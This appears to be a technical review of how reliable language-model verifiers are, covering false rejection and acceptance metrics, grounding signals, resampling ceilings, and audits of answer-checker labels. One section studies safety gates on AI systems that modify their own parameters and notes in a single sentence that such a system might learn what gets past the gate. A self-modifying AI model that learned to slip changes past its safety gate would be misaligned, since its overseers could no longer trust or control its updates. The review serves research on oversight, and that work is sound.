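# How reliable language-model verifiers are: false rejection, grounding signals and model size

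## What a verifier is and how its mistakes are counted

A language-model verifier is a large language model that judges whether a candidate answer is correct, then accepts or rejects it. The candidate comes from a solver, which is usually another model and sometimes the same one. The term also covers checking programs that a language model writes. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write such programs for tasks like serving a bank customer through a set of software tools. A solver needs only one valid way to do the task, but the program has to accept every valid way and reject everything else. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra wrote a program whose list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set as a result.

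A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct answer, and a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong one. How much harm each mistake does depends on what the verifier is used for.

Many verifiers choose among sampled answers, since a model that attempts a hard problem dozens of times often gets it right at least once. In rejection sampling, the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. In best-of-N, the verifier scores N attempts and the one with the highest score is selected. Self-consistency needs no verifier and simply takes the most common final answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 32 attempts per problem. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time. Best-of-N with a small verifier of 1.5 billion parameters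 reached 60.8%, less than the 66.6% from self-consistency. Adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and taking the answer with the highest total gave 68.8%. A false rejection does little harm in this setting as long as another correct attempt gets through.

Verifiers also grade benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. Much of this grading used to rely on exact text matching, but *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that reasoning models now write long, varied responses and that the same correct answer can take many forms. A false rejection here lowers the solver's published score.

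In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier's verdict is the reward. The model produces a batch of responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes responses that score above the batch average more likely. A false rejection can therefore push the model away from a correct response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in these rewards.

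### Reasoned verdicts and bare scores

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A discriminative verifier reads the problem and the answer and outputs a single number, which takes far less computation. Montgomery and colleagues measured the computation for 32 solutions to an AIME problem. Producing the solutions took about 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. A generative verifier called Heimdall used another 3.1 × 10^16 to check all 32 once, while their discriminative verifier used 4.1 × 10^14, about 2% of what producing the solutions took. Part of that gap comes from model size, since Heimdall was built from a 32-billion-parameter model.

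The two designs overlap. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model that learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, with the probability of "Yes" serving as the score. A score also becomes a verdict once someone picks a threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce false acceptances and add false rejections, so the same scoring model can look strict or lenient depending on the threshold chosen after training.

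### What the verifier has to go on

In reference-based verification, the verifier receives the question, the candidate and the correct answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (2025) treats this as a yes/no classification. Much of the task is comparison, such as deciding whether 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. In reference-free verification, the verifier judges the candidate without being given the correct answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Variation in Verification* because people who use verifiers to choose among samples usually don't have the correct answer.

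A reference answer is one example of a grounding signal, though that term has no settled definition. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language researchers used "grounding" for any link between text and data or images, while cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers establish what they both know. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define it more narrowly, in a way they can measure. Their judges assess text about an image. The researchers edit the image so that a false statement in the text becomes true, and count how often the verdict changes. They then subtract how often it changes after an edit that doesn't affect whether the statement is true. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfectly grounded one scores 1. But a judge that always gives the wrong verdict also scores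 1, because its verdict still changes exactly when the truth does.

In this report, a grounding signal is any information that makes a verdict depend on whether the answer is correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a judge working without one. Someone asked a question-answering system the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, since nothing in its wording could have revealed the error. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage contained a price range per square foot.

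Besides reference answers and source documents, the main kinds of grounding signal are executed tests, formal proofs and the verifier's own solution to the problem. For code, a checker runs the program against a set of tests. For mathematics in a formal language such as Lean, a program called a kernel checks the proof. All of these signals can lead to wrong verdicts. A reference answer may be only one of several acceptable answers, and a set of tests may miss a bug. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that a kernel can accept a proof of a formal statement that does not match the original problem. They add that a timeout during a proof check does not show that the proof is wrong, so a system that treats timeouts as rejections may discard correct proofs.

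The verifier's own solution is the doubtful item on the list. A verifier that solves the problem itself has an answer to compare against, but it may repeat the solver's mistake. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from, and gives no credit for an answer from another language model because it is "external but not independent": the two models' errors have a common source. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) has a similar ranking, with proof checkers at the top, models acting as judges lower down and a model's own confidence at the bottom. The least reliable signals cover the most tasks. For many questions the verifier's own attempt is the only signal available, and experiments are needed to show how much it helps.

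### From four counts to error rates

Every measure of a verifier compares its verdicts with ground truth, the real correctness of the answers, which researchers have to approximate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared the solver's final answer with a stored one where a problem has a single solution, and applied the rules of the puzzle where it has several, as in Sudoku. Zhou and colleagues used a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal, plus a language model to find correct answers that the program had missed. Such labels contain mistakes, and they also depend on how researchers define "correct". Gupta and Joshi observe that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning.

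Once each answer has been labelled correct or wrong, every verdict falls into one of four groups. Most papers write TP for correct answers that the verifier accepts, FN for correct answers that it rejects, FP for wrong answers that it accepts and TN for wrong answers that it rejects. All the measures come from these counts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

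| Measure | Formula | Names in other papers |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | FN / (TP + FN) | false negative rate (FNR); 1 − TPR; 1 − recall; 1 − sensitivity |
| False acceptance rate | FP / (FP + TN) | false positive rate (FPR); 1 − TNR; 1 − specificity |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | macro-recall |
| Signal strength (J) | TPR − FPR | Youden's J; informedness |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | positive predictive value |
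| Verifier gain | precision − solver accuracy | verification gain, with small differences |

Terms such as "false positive" and "recall" vary in meaning between papers, because some papers treat finding an error as the positive result. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) calls the rejection of a correct piece of reasoning a "false alarm", which is a false positive under that convention. Kumar and colleagues define recall as the share of real defects that the judge finds. A recall of 90% can therefore mean that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers or that it catches 90% of errors. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

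*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, from the overall error rate, which is the share of all answers that it misjudges. If the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, the overall error rate is roughly the false rejection rate times the solver's accuracy. For example, if the solver is right 30% of the time, a verifier with a 20% false rejection rate has an overall error rate of only about 6%.

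Papers also differ in how they count cases where the verifier crashes or runs out of space before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues discard these cases, and Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance. Yin and colleagues (*VerifierBench*) give no credit, so a crash on a valid solution lowers the TPR as much as a rejection does. Across their 19 models, explicit rejections made up between 57.1% and 100% of the valid solutions that were not accepted. For some models, therefore, 1 − TPR is well above the rate of explicit false rejection.

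Neither error rate is very informative alone, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. J combines them and equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A verifier that rejects everything, accepts everything or flips a coin has a J of 0. Balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) / 2, gives the same information on a different scale. *VerifierBench* uses J, expressed as a percentage, as its main score. GPT-6-astra came first with 62.1, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones.

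Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a reason to prefer J for comparing models. If a solver's true accuracy is p, the verifier accepts TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of its answers. The difference between two solvers' accepted shares is therefore J times the difference between their true accuracies. Gupta and Joshi find that J also scales the average reward signal in training, as long as the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

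J weights the two error rates equally, which does not suit every use. In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for safety violations, which make up 8.3% of the material. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49. Judge A is better for comparing how often models misbehave. But Judge B's flags are correct 41% of the time, against 32% for Judge A's, so Judge B is better for someone who has to act on a single flag.

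### How far to trust one verdict

A verifier that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Suppose it checks 1,000 answers from a weak solver, 300 of them correct, and 1,000 from a strong solver, 900 of them correct.

| | 300 correct | 900 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 240 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 | 10 |
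| Correct answers rejected | 60 | 180 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 630 | 90 |
| Precision | 77% | 99% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 9% | 67% |
| Verifier gain | 47 points | 9 points |

With the weak solver, the verifier accepts 310 answers, and 77% of them are correct. Its rejections are quite reliable, since only 60 of the 690 rejected answers are correct. With the strong solver, the same verifier's acceptances are almost always right, but two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes, because 180 of the 270 rejected answers are correct.

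The general formulas need the solver's accuracy p alongside the two error rates, FRR for false rejection and FAR for false acceptance:

Precision = p(1 − FRR) / [p(1 − FRR) + (1 − p)FAR]

Share of rejected answers that are correct = p × FRR / [p × FRR + (1 − p)(1 − FAR)]

With this verifier, a rejected answer is more likely right than wrong once the solver's accuracy passes about 82%. J can still be used to compare solvers, the purpose Collot and colleagues give it. The verifier accepts 31% of the weak solver's answers and 73% of the strong solver's, a difference of 42 points, which is 0.7 times the true difference of 60. But the two error rates alone are not enough to tell whether a particular rejected answer is wrong.

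A verifier's scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that 30% of answers scored 0.3 are correct. *E-valuator* (2025) shows that even with calibrated scores, rejecting every answer that scores 0.01 or less does not guarantee a false rejection rate below 1%. Suppose 10,000 answers score 0.005 and another 100 score 0.5. Each group contains 50 correct answers. The rule rejects the whole first group, which contains half of all the correct answers, even though each rejection had a 99.5% chance of being right.

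Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the solver's accuracy, because precision is the accuracy that rejection sampling approaches as the number of attempts grows. In the example, the gain falls from 47 points to 9 as the solver improves, partly because a solver that is 90% accurate leaves room for a gain of at most 10 points. Zhou and colleagues calculate a similar quantity for each problem and then average the results. If the verifier rejects every attempt at a problem, they use the solver's unfiltered accuracy, so the problem counts as zero gain in the average, whereas precision computed over all accepted answers would leave it out.

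The example also makes the verifier look too reliable, because it holds both error rates fixed as the solver improves. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers from stronger solvers are harder to detect, so a false acceptance rate measured on a weak solver's answers may be too low for a strong solver.

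## Mathematical limits on what a verdict can show

### One verdict as a change in the odds

The precision formula is easier to use when it is written in odds. If a solver is right with probability p, the odds that one of its answers is correct are p / (1 − p), so a solver that is right 30% of the time has odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, an accepted answer is correct with probability p × TPR divided by the overall chance of acceptance, and wrong with probability (1 − p) × FAR divided by the same number. Dividing the first by the second removes the overall chance of acceptance:

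Odds of being correct after acceptance = [p / (1 − p)] × (TPR / FAR)

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calls the last factor the verifier's discrimination, known in statistics as a likelihood ratio. The verifier in the worked example accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its ratio is 8. Acceptance therefore raises the weak solver's odds of being correct from 3:7 to 24:7, which is the 77% precision found earlier, and the strong solver's from 9:1 to 72:1.

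A rejection instead multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by FRR / (1 − FAR), which is 2/9 for this verifier. The strong solver's odds of 9 to 1 become 2 to 1, so a rejected answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. False rejection affects what a rejection shows more than what an acceptance shows. If the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 20%, the multiplier for an acceptance only drops from 9.5 to 8, but a rejected answer's odds of being correct become four times as high.

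The likelihood ratio explains how a verifier with a lower J can still give more reliable verdicts, as Judge B did in the safety example. A verifier that accepts 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.29, but its acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a factor of 30.

If verifiers' errors are independent, requiring several to accept an answer multiplies together their ratios of true to false acceptance rates. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 4. After five acceptances, the answer is correct with probability 99.92%, but the combined check has a false rejection rate of 67%. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so additional acceptances raise the probability of correctness by less than this calculation implies.

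Even for one verdict, the formula assumes that a single pair of error rates fits every answer. Real verifiers probably violate this assumption more than any other. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found on three coding benchmarks that a verifier accepts a larger share of wrong programs when the solver is more capable. If the strong solver's wrong answers passed 40% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the precision would fall from 99% to 95%.

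### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a solver cannot get around a weak verifier by trying again if the verifier ever accepts wrong answers.

Suppose the solver draws independent answers to one question until the verifier accepts one. Each draw ends in a correct acceptance, with probability p × TPR, a wrong acceptance, with probability (1 − p) × FAR, or a rejection. After a rejection, the next draw has the same probabilities. The answer accepted after several attempts is therefore exactly as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first, so retrying can't raise accuracy above the verifier's precision. More attempts only raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer.

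Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts as the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. The table applies this formula to a solver that is right 30% of the time.

| False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio | Average attempts per accepted answer | Success within 5 attempts | Ceiling |
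|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 3.2 | 65% | 77% |
| 60% | 5% | 8 | 6.5 | 44% | 77% |
| 60% | 10% | 4 | 5.3 | 41% | 63% |
| 60% | 0% | infinite | 8.3 | 47% | 100% |

If a verifier never accepts wrong answers, a 60% false rejection rate only increases the number of attempts needed. The same is true when false acceptance falls in proportion to true acceptance, as it does between the first two rows. But if the verifier rejects more correct answers while still accepting 10% of the wrong ones, the ceiling drops from 77% to 63%. This could happen with a verifier that tends to reject an unusual but valid answer format, since its extra rejections would fall mainly on correct answers.

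Stroebl and colleagues treat false rejection as the smaller problem, because a system can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. They acknowledge that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, so sampling would never help, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. In *VerifierBench*, a checking program rejected all nine valid solutions because of one missing tool, which suggests that it does happen.

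Their argument also depends on allowing many attempts. Iyengar proves that over N attempts, false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times the average false acceptance rate. With a 1% rate and five attempts, that is at most 5 percentage points. For the 30% solver, raising the false rejection rate from 20% to 60% lowers the chance of success over five attempts by about 27 points, even with no false acceptances. When few attempts are allowed, false rejection can therefore easily do more harm than false acceptance.

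Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and longer test suites as ground truth. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and in many cases no amount of resampling could bring a weaker model up to the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. They deliberately excluded false rejections by dropping 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some program passed the longer tests but failed the original ones. They report that this made no significant difference to their results, but it means the experiment can't measure the effect of false rejection.

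#### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The proof covers one question at a time. When a set mixes easy and hard questions, a rejection is evidence that the question is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and 58% of tasks are easy. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

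Accepted answers are correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Precision falls because a task is less likely to be easy if the verifier has rejected an answer to it. The first rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. A system that samples until every task has an accepted answer gets 72% of tasks right, compared with the 84% precision measured on single attempts. Precision pooled over a whole benchmark can therefore overstate the accuracy of rejection sampling.

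Real tasks most clearly violate the assumption that all problems are equally hard. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Nearly every answer the verifier accepts on those 44 problems is wrong.

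### The ceiling and the ROC curve

A verifier that outputs a score has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. Its ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false acceptance rate for all thresholds. The most lenient threshold accepts everything and lies in the top right corner. Stricter thresholds lie closer to the bottom left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a single question, this curve and the solver's accuracy together determine how well both rejection sampling and best-of-N perform. As the threshold gets stricter, the likelihood ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the bottom left corner. If that slope is m, the ceiling is

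m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

This is the odds formula again, with m as the multiplier. The one exception is when some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, in which case rejection sampling reaches 100% accuracy with a finite average number of samples.

For example, suppose p is 30% and the curve starts as a straight line with a slope of 20. The accuracy of accepted answers then has a ceiling of 90%. A threshold that accepts 20% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones reaches this ceiling and needs 15 attempts per accepted answer on average. A stricter threshold that accepts only 2% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones has the same accuracy but needs 149 attempts.

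Rejection sampling and best-of-N have the same accuracy ceiling. Before they reach it, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, provided the ROC curve is concave (never bends upwards). But nobody knows in advance how many attempts rejection sampling will take on a given question.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that accuracy on a small budget can't be used to predict accuracy on a large one. Early gains depend on the top right of the curve and later gains on the bottom left, and the shape of one part is little help in predicting the other. Without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as the budget grows, but it may stop improving or rise to 100%.

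In an experiment with a small solver, Qwen3-1.7B, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but a noticeable gap opened up with more. Comparing verifier sizes using only a few attempts can therefore miss a real difference between them.

The same ceiling may limit training. Suppose a model learns from a verifier's accept-or-reject reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling would produce. Actual training may fall short of the best policy.

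The assumption that the curve is smooth near the corner is doubtful. Dorner and colleagues had their verifiers score answers from 0 to 10, which let many answers share the top score. No threshold can separate those answers, and Iyengar proves that the ceiling for best-of-N is then the precision within the top-scoring group. To imitate a stricter threshold on individual questions, Dorner and colleagues had to reject some top-scoring answers at random, which uses more attempts without improving accuracy.

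Verifier performance at very low false acceptance rates is also hard to measure. If 700 of 1,000 sampled answers are wrong, a false acceptance rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one accepted wrong answer. An estimate of the ceiling from such a sample therefore relies on a handful of cases at best.

### How much information a verdict carries

Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding log-odds. In base 2, an acceptance that multiplies the odds by 8 adds 3 bits to the log-odds, and a rejection that multiplies them by 2/9 subtracts 2.17 bits. The example verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so its verdict raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.17, or about 1.97 bits, on average.

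This average is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly data from one distribution tend to favour that distribution over another. The two distributions here are the verdicts on correct answers and the verdicts on wrong answers. If they are identical, the divergence is zero and the verdict cannot help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Aksu proves the general result that, for scores as well as yes/no verdicts, the expected gain in log-odds for a correct answer equals the KL divergence of its verdict distribution from that of a wrong answer.

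The measure shows a drawback of false rejection that the resampling ceiling does not. The first two verifiers in the table above both have a ceiling of 77%, but the one with a 20% false rejection rate provides 1.97 bits per verdict on a correct answer, while the one with a 60% rate provides 0.80. A solver with unlimited attempts can make up the difference by sampling more, but someone with only one answer to check cannot.

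Aksu then uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A verifier computes its verdict from the evidence it receives, perhaps with some randomness, so the verdict can't carry more information about correctness than the evidence does. In the earlier example about the cost of adding a storey, a larger judge that read only the reply would have missed the error too.

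This limit is much weaker for mathematics. An arithmetic problem and a proposed answer already determine whether the answer is right, so the inequality rules nothing out. The verifier's difficulty is working out what they imply, so solving the problem again can improve the verdict even though it adds no information in the technical sense.

Aksu's conclusion that checks which reread the same evidence are redundant would hold for a verifier that already uses its evidence perfectly, but no language model does. In practice, the theorem is most useful when the verifier lacks facts, because it shows that better reasoning can help only so much. It is least useful when the verifier has the facts but has not reasoned through them. The formula for the expected gain also assumes that the reader of the verdict knows the verifier's error rates on that kind of question, which is rarely true.

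### Gating a system that modifies itself

A verifier that makes thousands of decisions in a row must meet a stricter requirement, because even a small false acceptance rate adds up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. An unsafe change corresponds to a wrong answer, and a safe change to a correct one.

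Scrivens requires the false acceptance rates to sum to a finite total over all steps, so that the system has a chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the true positive rates to sum to infinity, so that the system never stops improving. The finite total forces the false acceptance rate towards zero, and the question is how quickly the true positive rate must fall with it.

The main theorem bounds it at every step:

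TPR ≤ C × FAR^β, with β between 0 and 1

The gate in effect accepts every change that falls inside some region of the possible changes. If safe and unsafe changes overlap, a region that contains very few of the unsafe ones cannot contain many of the safe ones either. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, makes this precise. If the false acceptance rate at step n shrinks like 1/n^p, with p above 1, the false acceptance rates have a finite sum, and Scrivens shows that the true positive rates must have one too. The false rejection rate therefore climbs towards 100%, and the system eventually stops improving.

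The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate examines. Any region that contains some of the safe changes also contains some of the unsafe ones, and the ratio between the two is not extreme too often.
- The distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same over time.
- The false acceptance rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p. Scrivens acknowledges that with a slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln² n), an ideal classifier might meet both requirements.

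A second theorem covers a fixed number of steps. Suppose that the gate's scores are normally distributed for both unsafe and safe changes, with the mean for safe changes one standard deviation higher. The false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1 over the run, so if every proposed change were unsafe, the gate would accept at most one on average. The best policy is to spread this allowance evenly across the steps.

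Each of the 100 steps gets a false acceptance rate of 1%. That puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe changes, which is 1.33 above the average for safe ones. Only 9.24% of safe changes score that high, so if all 100 proposals were safe, the gate would accept about nine.

| Steps | False acceptance rate per step | False rejection rate | Safe changes accepted if all are safe |
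|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90.8% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.67% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.991% | 87.2 |

The gate's acceptances become more trustworthy as it gets stricter, with the likelihood ratio rising from about 9 to about 87, but it ends up accepting almost nothing. A separation of one standard deviation may also be optimistic. Scrivens cites measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 on three physical control systems, and at a separation of 0.1 the same formula allows only about 1.3 accepted changes in 100.

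#### Why a proof-based check escapes

A sound check accepts a change only when it can prove that the change is safe, so its false acceptance rate is zero at every step. Scrivens's example starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin. If the system's behaviour can shift by at most a known amount per unit of change in the parameters, then every change smaller than the margin divided by that amount must be safe. The check accepts those changes and rejects all others. It never uses the allowance for false acceptances, so it does not need to become stricter over time.

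The difference seems to come simply from the information each method uses, rather than from the structural gap between classification and verification that Scrivens describes. The distance check is itself an accept-or-reject rule. The theorem does not apply to it because no change within the proven distance is unsafe, so the overlap assumption fails for the information the check uses. A classifier that used the same distance could apply the same rule. The proof shows where the safe region lies, but a classifier working from a coarse summary of the change has no such region to find.

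Sound checks still reject many safe changes. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes sampled from the accepted region were safe, and the effective true positive rate was 35%. But Scrivens estimated the bound on the model's behaviour from samples and added a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. With a fully derived bound for an architecture the size of Qwen-7B, the accepted region allowed only about two steps of ordinary training. Going further requires a new proof from the model's new position.

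The assumption that distributions don't change looks the weakest for a real self-modifying system. As the system changes, the kinds of modification it proposes will probably change too, and if it learns what gets past the gate, the measured error rates will no longer apply. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only if the overlap stays within a fixed limit and the false acceptance rate shrinks faster.

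### Learning a verifier from labelled examples

All these results take the verifier's error rates as given. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many labelled examples it takes to learn a verifier with low error rates. Their verifiers read a solution step by step and reject it at the first step they judge faulty.

In the simplest case, the learner has a finite list of H candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives random solutions labelled as correct or faulty, with the first faulty step marked, and keeps any candidate that makes no mistakes on them. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

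m = (1/ε) × [ln H + ln(1/δ)]

examples are enough to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, that comes to about 370 labelled solutions. With a trillion candidates it is about 645, since the requirement grows only with the logarithm of H.

This guarantee applies only to solutions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and Balcan and colleagues point out that ordinary use breaks that condition. When a verifier marks step 4 as wrong, the solver rewrites that step. The new solution comes from a different distribution because it depends on the verifier's feedback. With repeated attempts, the solver may eventually produce a faulty solution that the verifier accepts.

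They therefore also study verifiers that must never accept a faulty solution, however the solver produced it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, a logarithmic number of examples is again enough to meet this requirement on most problems. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, their method accepts a solution only when every candidate verifier still consistent with the examples accepts it. The method never accepts a faulty solution, but it rejects correct ones until the examples have ruled out the overly strict candidates.

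The number of examples needed now grows in proportion to H itself. For a million candidates, if the verifier may reject 5% of correct solutions on all but 5% of problems, their proof gives a bound of about 280 million examples. They also prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to H, so in the worst case a cleverer method would not help much.

These guarantees count a solution as correct only if a reference solver, which Balcan and colleagues call the gold standard reasoner, could have produced it. A valid proof by a method the solver could not have used counts as faulty, and rejecting it counts as a success. A verifier could therefore meet the guarantee in full and still reject correct work.

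Step-by-step checking also lets small errors build up. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of rejecting each correct step, it rejects 64% of correct 50-step solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2026) starts from a related problem, that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier grow as it guides a solver through a partly written answer.

A gate on self-modification needs a growing number of labelled examples. Scrivens calculates that for the false acceptance rate to shrink like 1/n^p, this number must grow like n^(2p), so a system that collects labels at a steady rate eventually runs short. The calculation uses a general learning guarantee, which shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary. If one of the candidates is perfect, the number given by Balcan and colleagues' formula grows only like n^p, but when p is above 1, it still eventually exceeds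 a steady supply of labels.

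## Audits of the labels and statistics used to measure false rejection

The formulas in the previous section assume that a verifier's error rates are known. In practice, researchers estimate these rates from labels, and mistakes in the labels can raise or lower the measured false rejection rate.

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and rejects 60 of the correct ones. Its false rejection rate is 10%. Now suppose the researchers label the answers with a program that marks 120 of the correct ones as wrong because of how they are written. If all 60 of the verifier's false rejections are among those 120, its measured false rejection rate is zero, and the other 60, which it accepted, count as false acceptances. Labelling wrong answers as correct can raise the measured rate. If the program's only mistake is to mark 20 of the 400 wrong answers as correct, a perfect verifier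 appears to reject 20 of 620 correct answers, or about 3%.

### Rejected answers that were correct

Training pipelines for mathematics often use a rule-based checker, which compares the solver's final answer with a reference answer without calling a language model. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how often one popular checker, Prime Verifier, rejects correct answers. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters made four attempts at each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required format.

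Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected answer with the reference. Xu and colleagues counted a false rejection only when both models judged the answer correct. They found 87,000 of these, or 38.5% of the rejected responses.

That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The false rejection rate is probably much lower. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If nearly all of them had the required format and all the accepted ones were correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, a false rejection rate of about 10%. If 30% of responses instead lacked the required format, the rate would be about 16%.

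The new labels look reliable as far as Xu and colleagues checked them. They reviewed 200 of the rejections labeled as false by hand and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. But they report no similar review of the 139,000 rejections they did not count as false. Some of those rejected answers may also be correct, since a single "incorrect" from either model kept an answer out of the count of false rejections.

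The most common cause of false rejection was natural language in the answer or the reference. In one case, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model had answered "odd". Formatting differences, such as spacing and missing units, came second. Notation differences came third, such as writing k < −5 where the reference gives the interval (−∞, −5). Grok-3-mini assigned these categories, so the ranking also depends on a model's judgment.

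A few of the examples in their taxonomy are debatable. In one, 1.3% counts as equivalent to a reference answer of 1.27%, and in another, 85.71 counts as equivalent to 600/7. A teacher who asked for an exact answer could fairly mark both wrong. Relabelling can't settle such cases, because the correct label depends on what the question asks for.

#### What repairing the rewards did

Xu and colleagues next trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, with Prime Verifier's verdicts as the reward. The verifier falsely rejected about 20% of the responses on average during training. By the end, it had falsely rejected at least one response to 46.7% of the problems for the first model and 50.5% for the second.

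The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight responses get the same reward, because none of them scores above the average. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about 50% of the problems. According to the language-model labels, every response was wrong on only 35% of the problems, so about 15% had a correct response that Prime Verifier rejected.

The problems Xu and colleagues chose may be unusually prone to false rejection. One selection criterion was a low measured pass rate, and a pass rate can be low because the checker keeps rejecting correct answers.

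TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on 159,000 labelled examples to correct the rewards. It checks only answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, so it can correct false rejections but not existing false acceptances, and it may add new ones. Using it added a 6% overhead to training.

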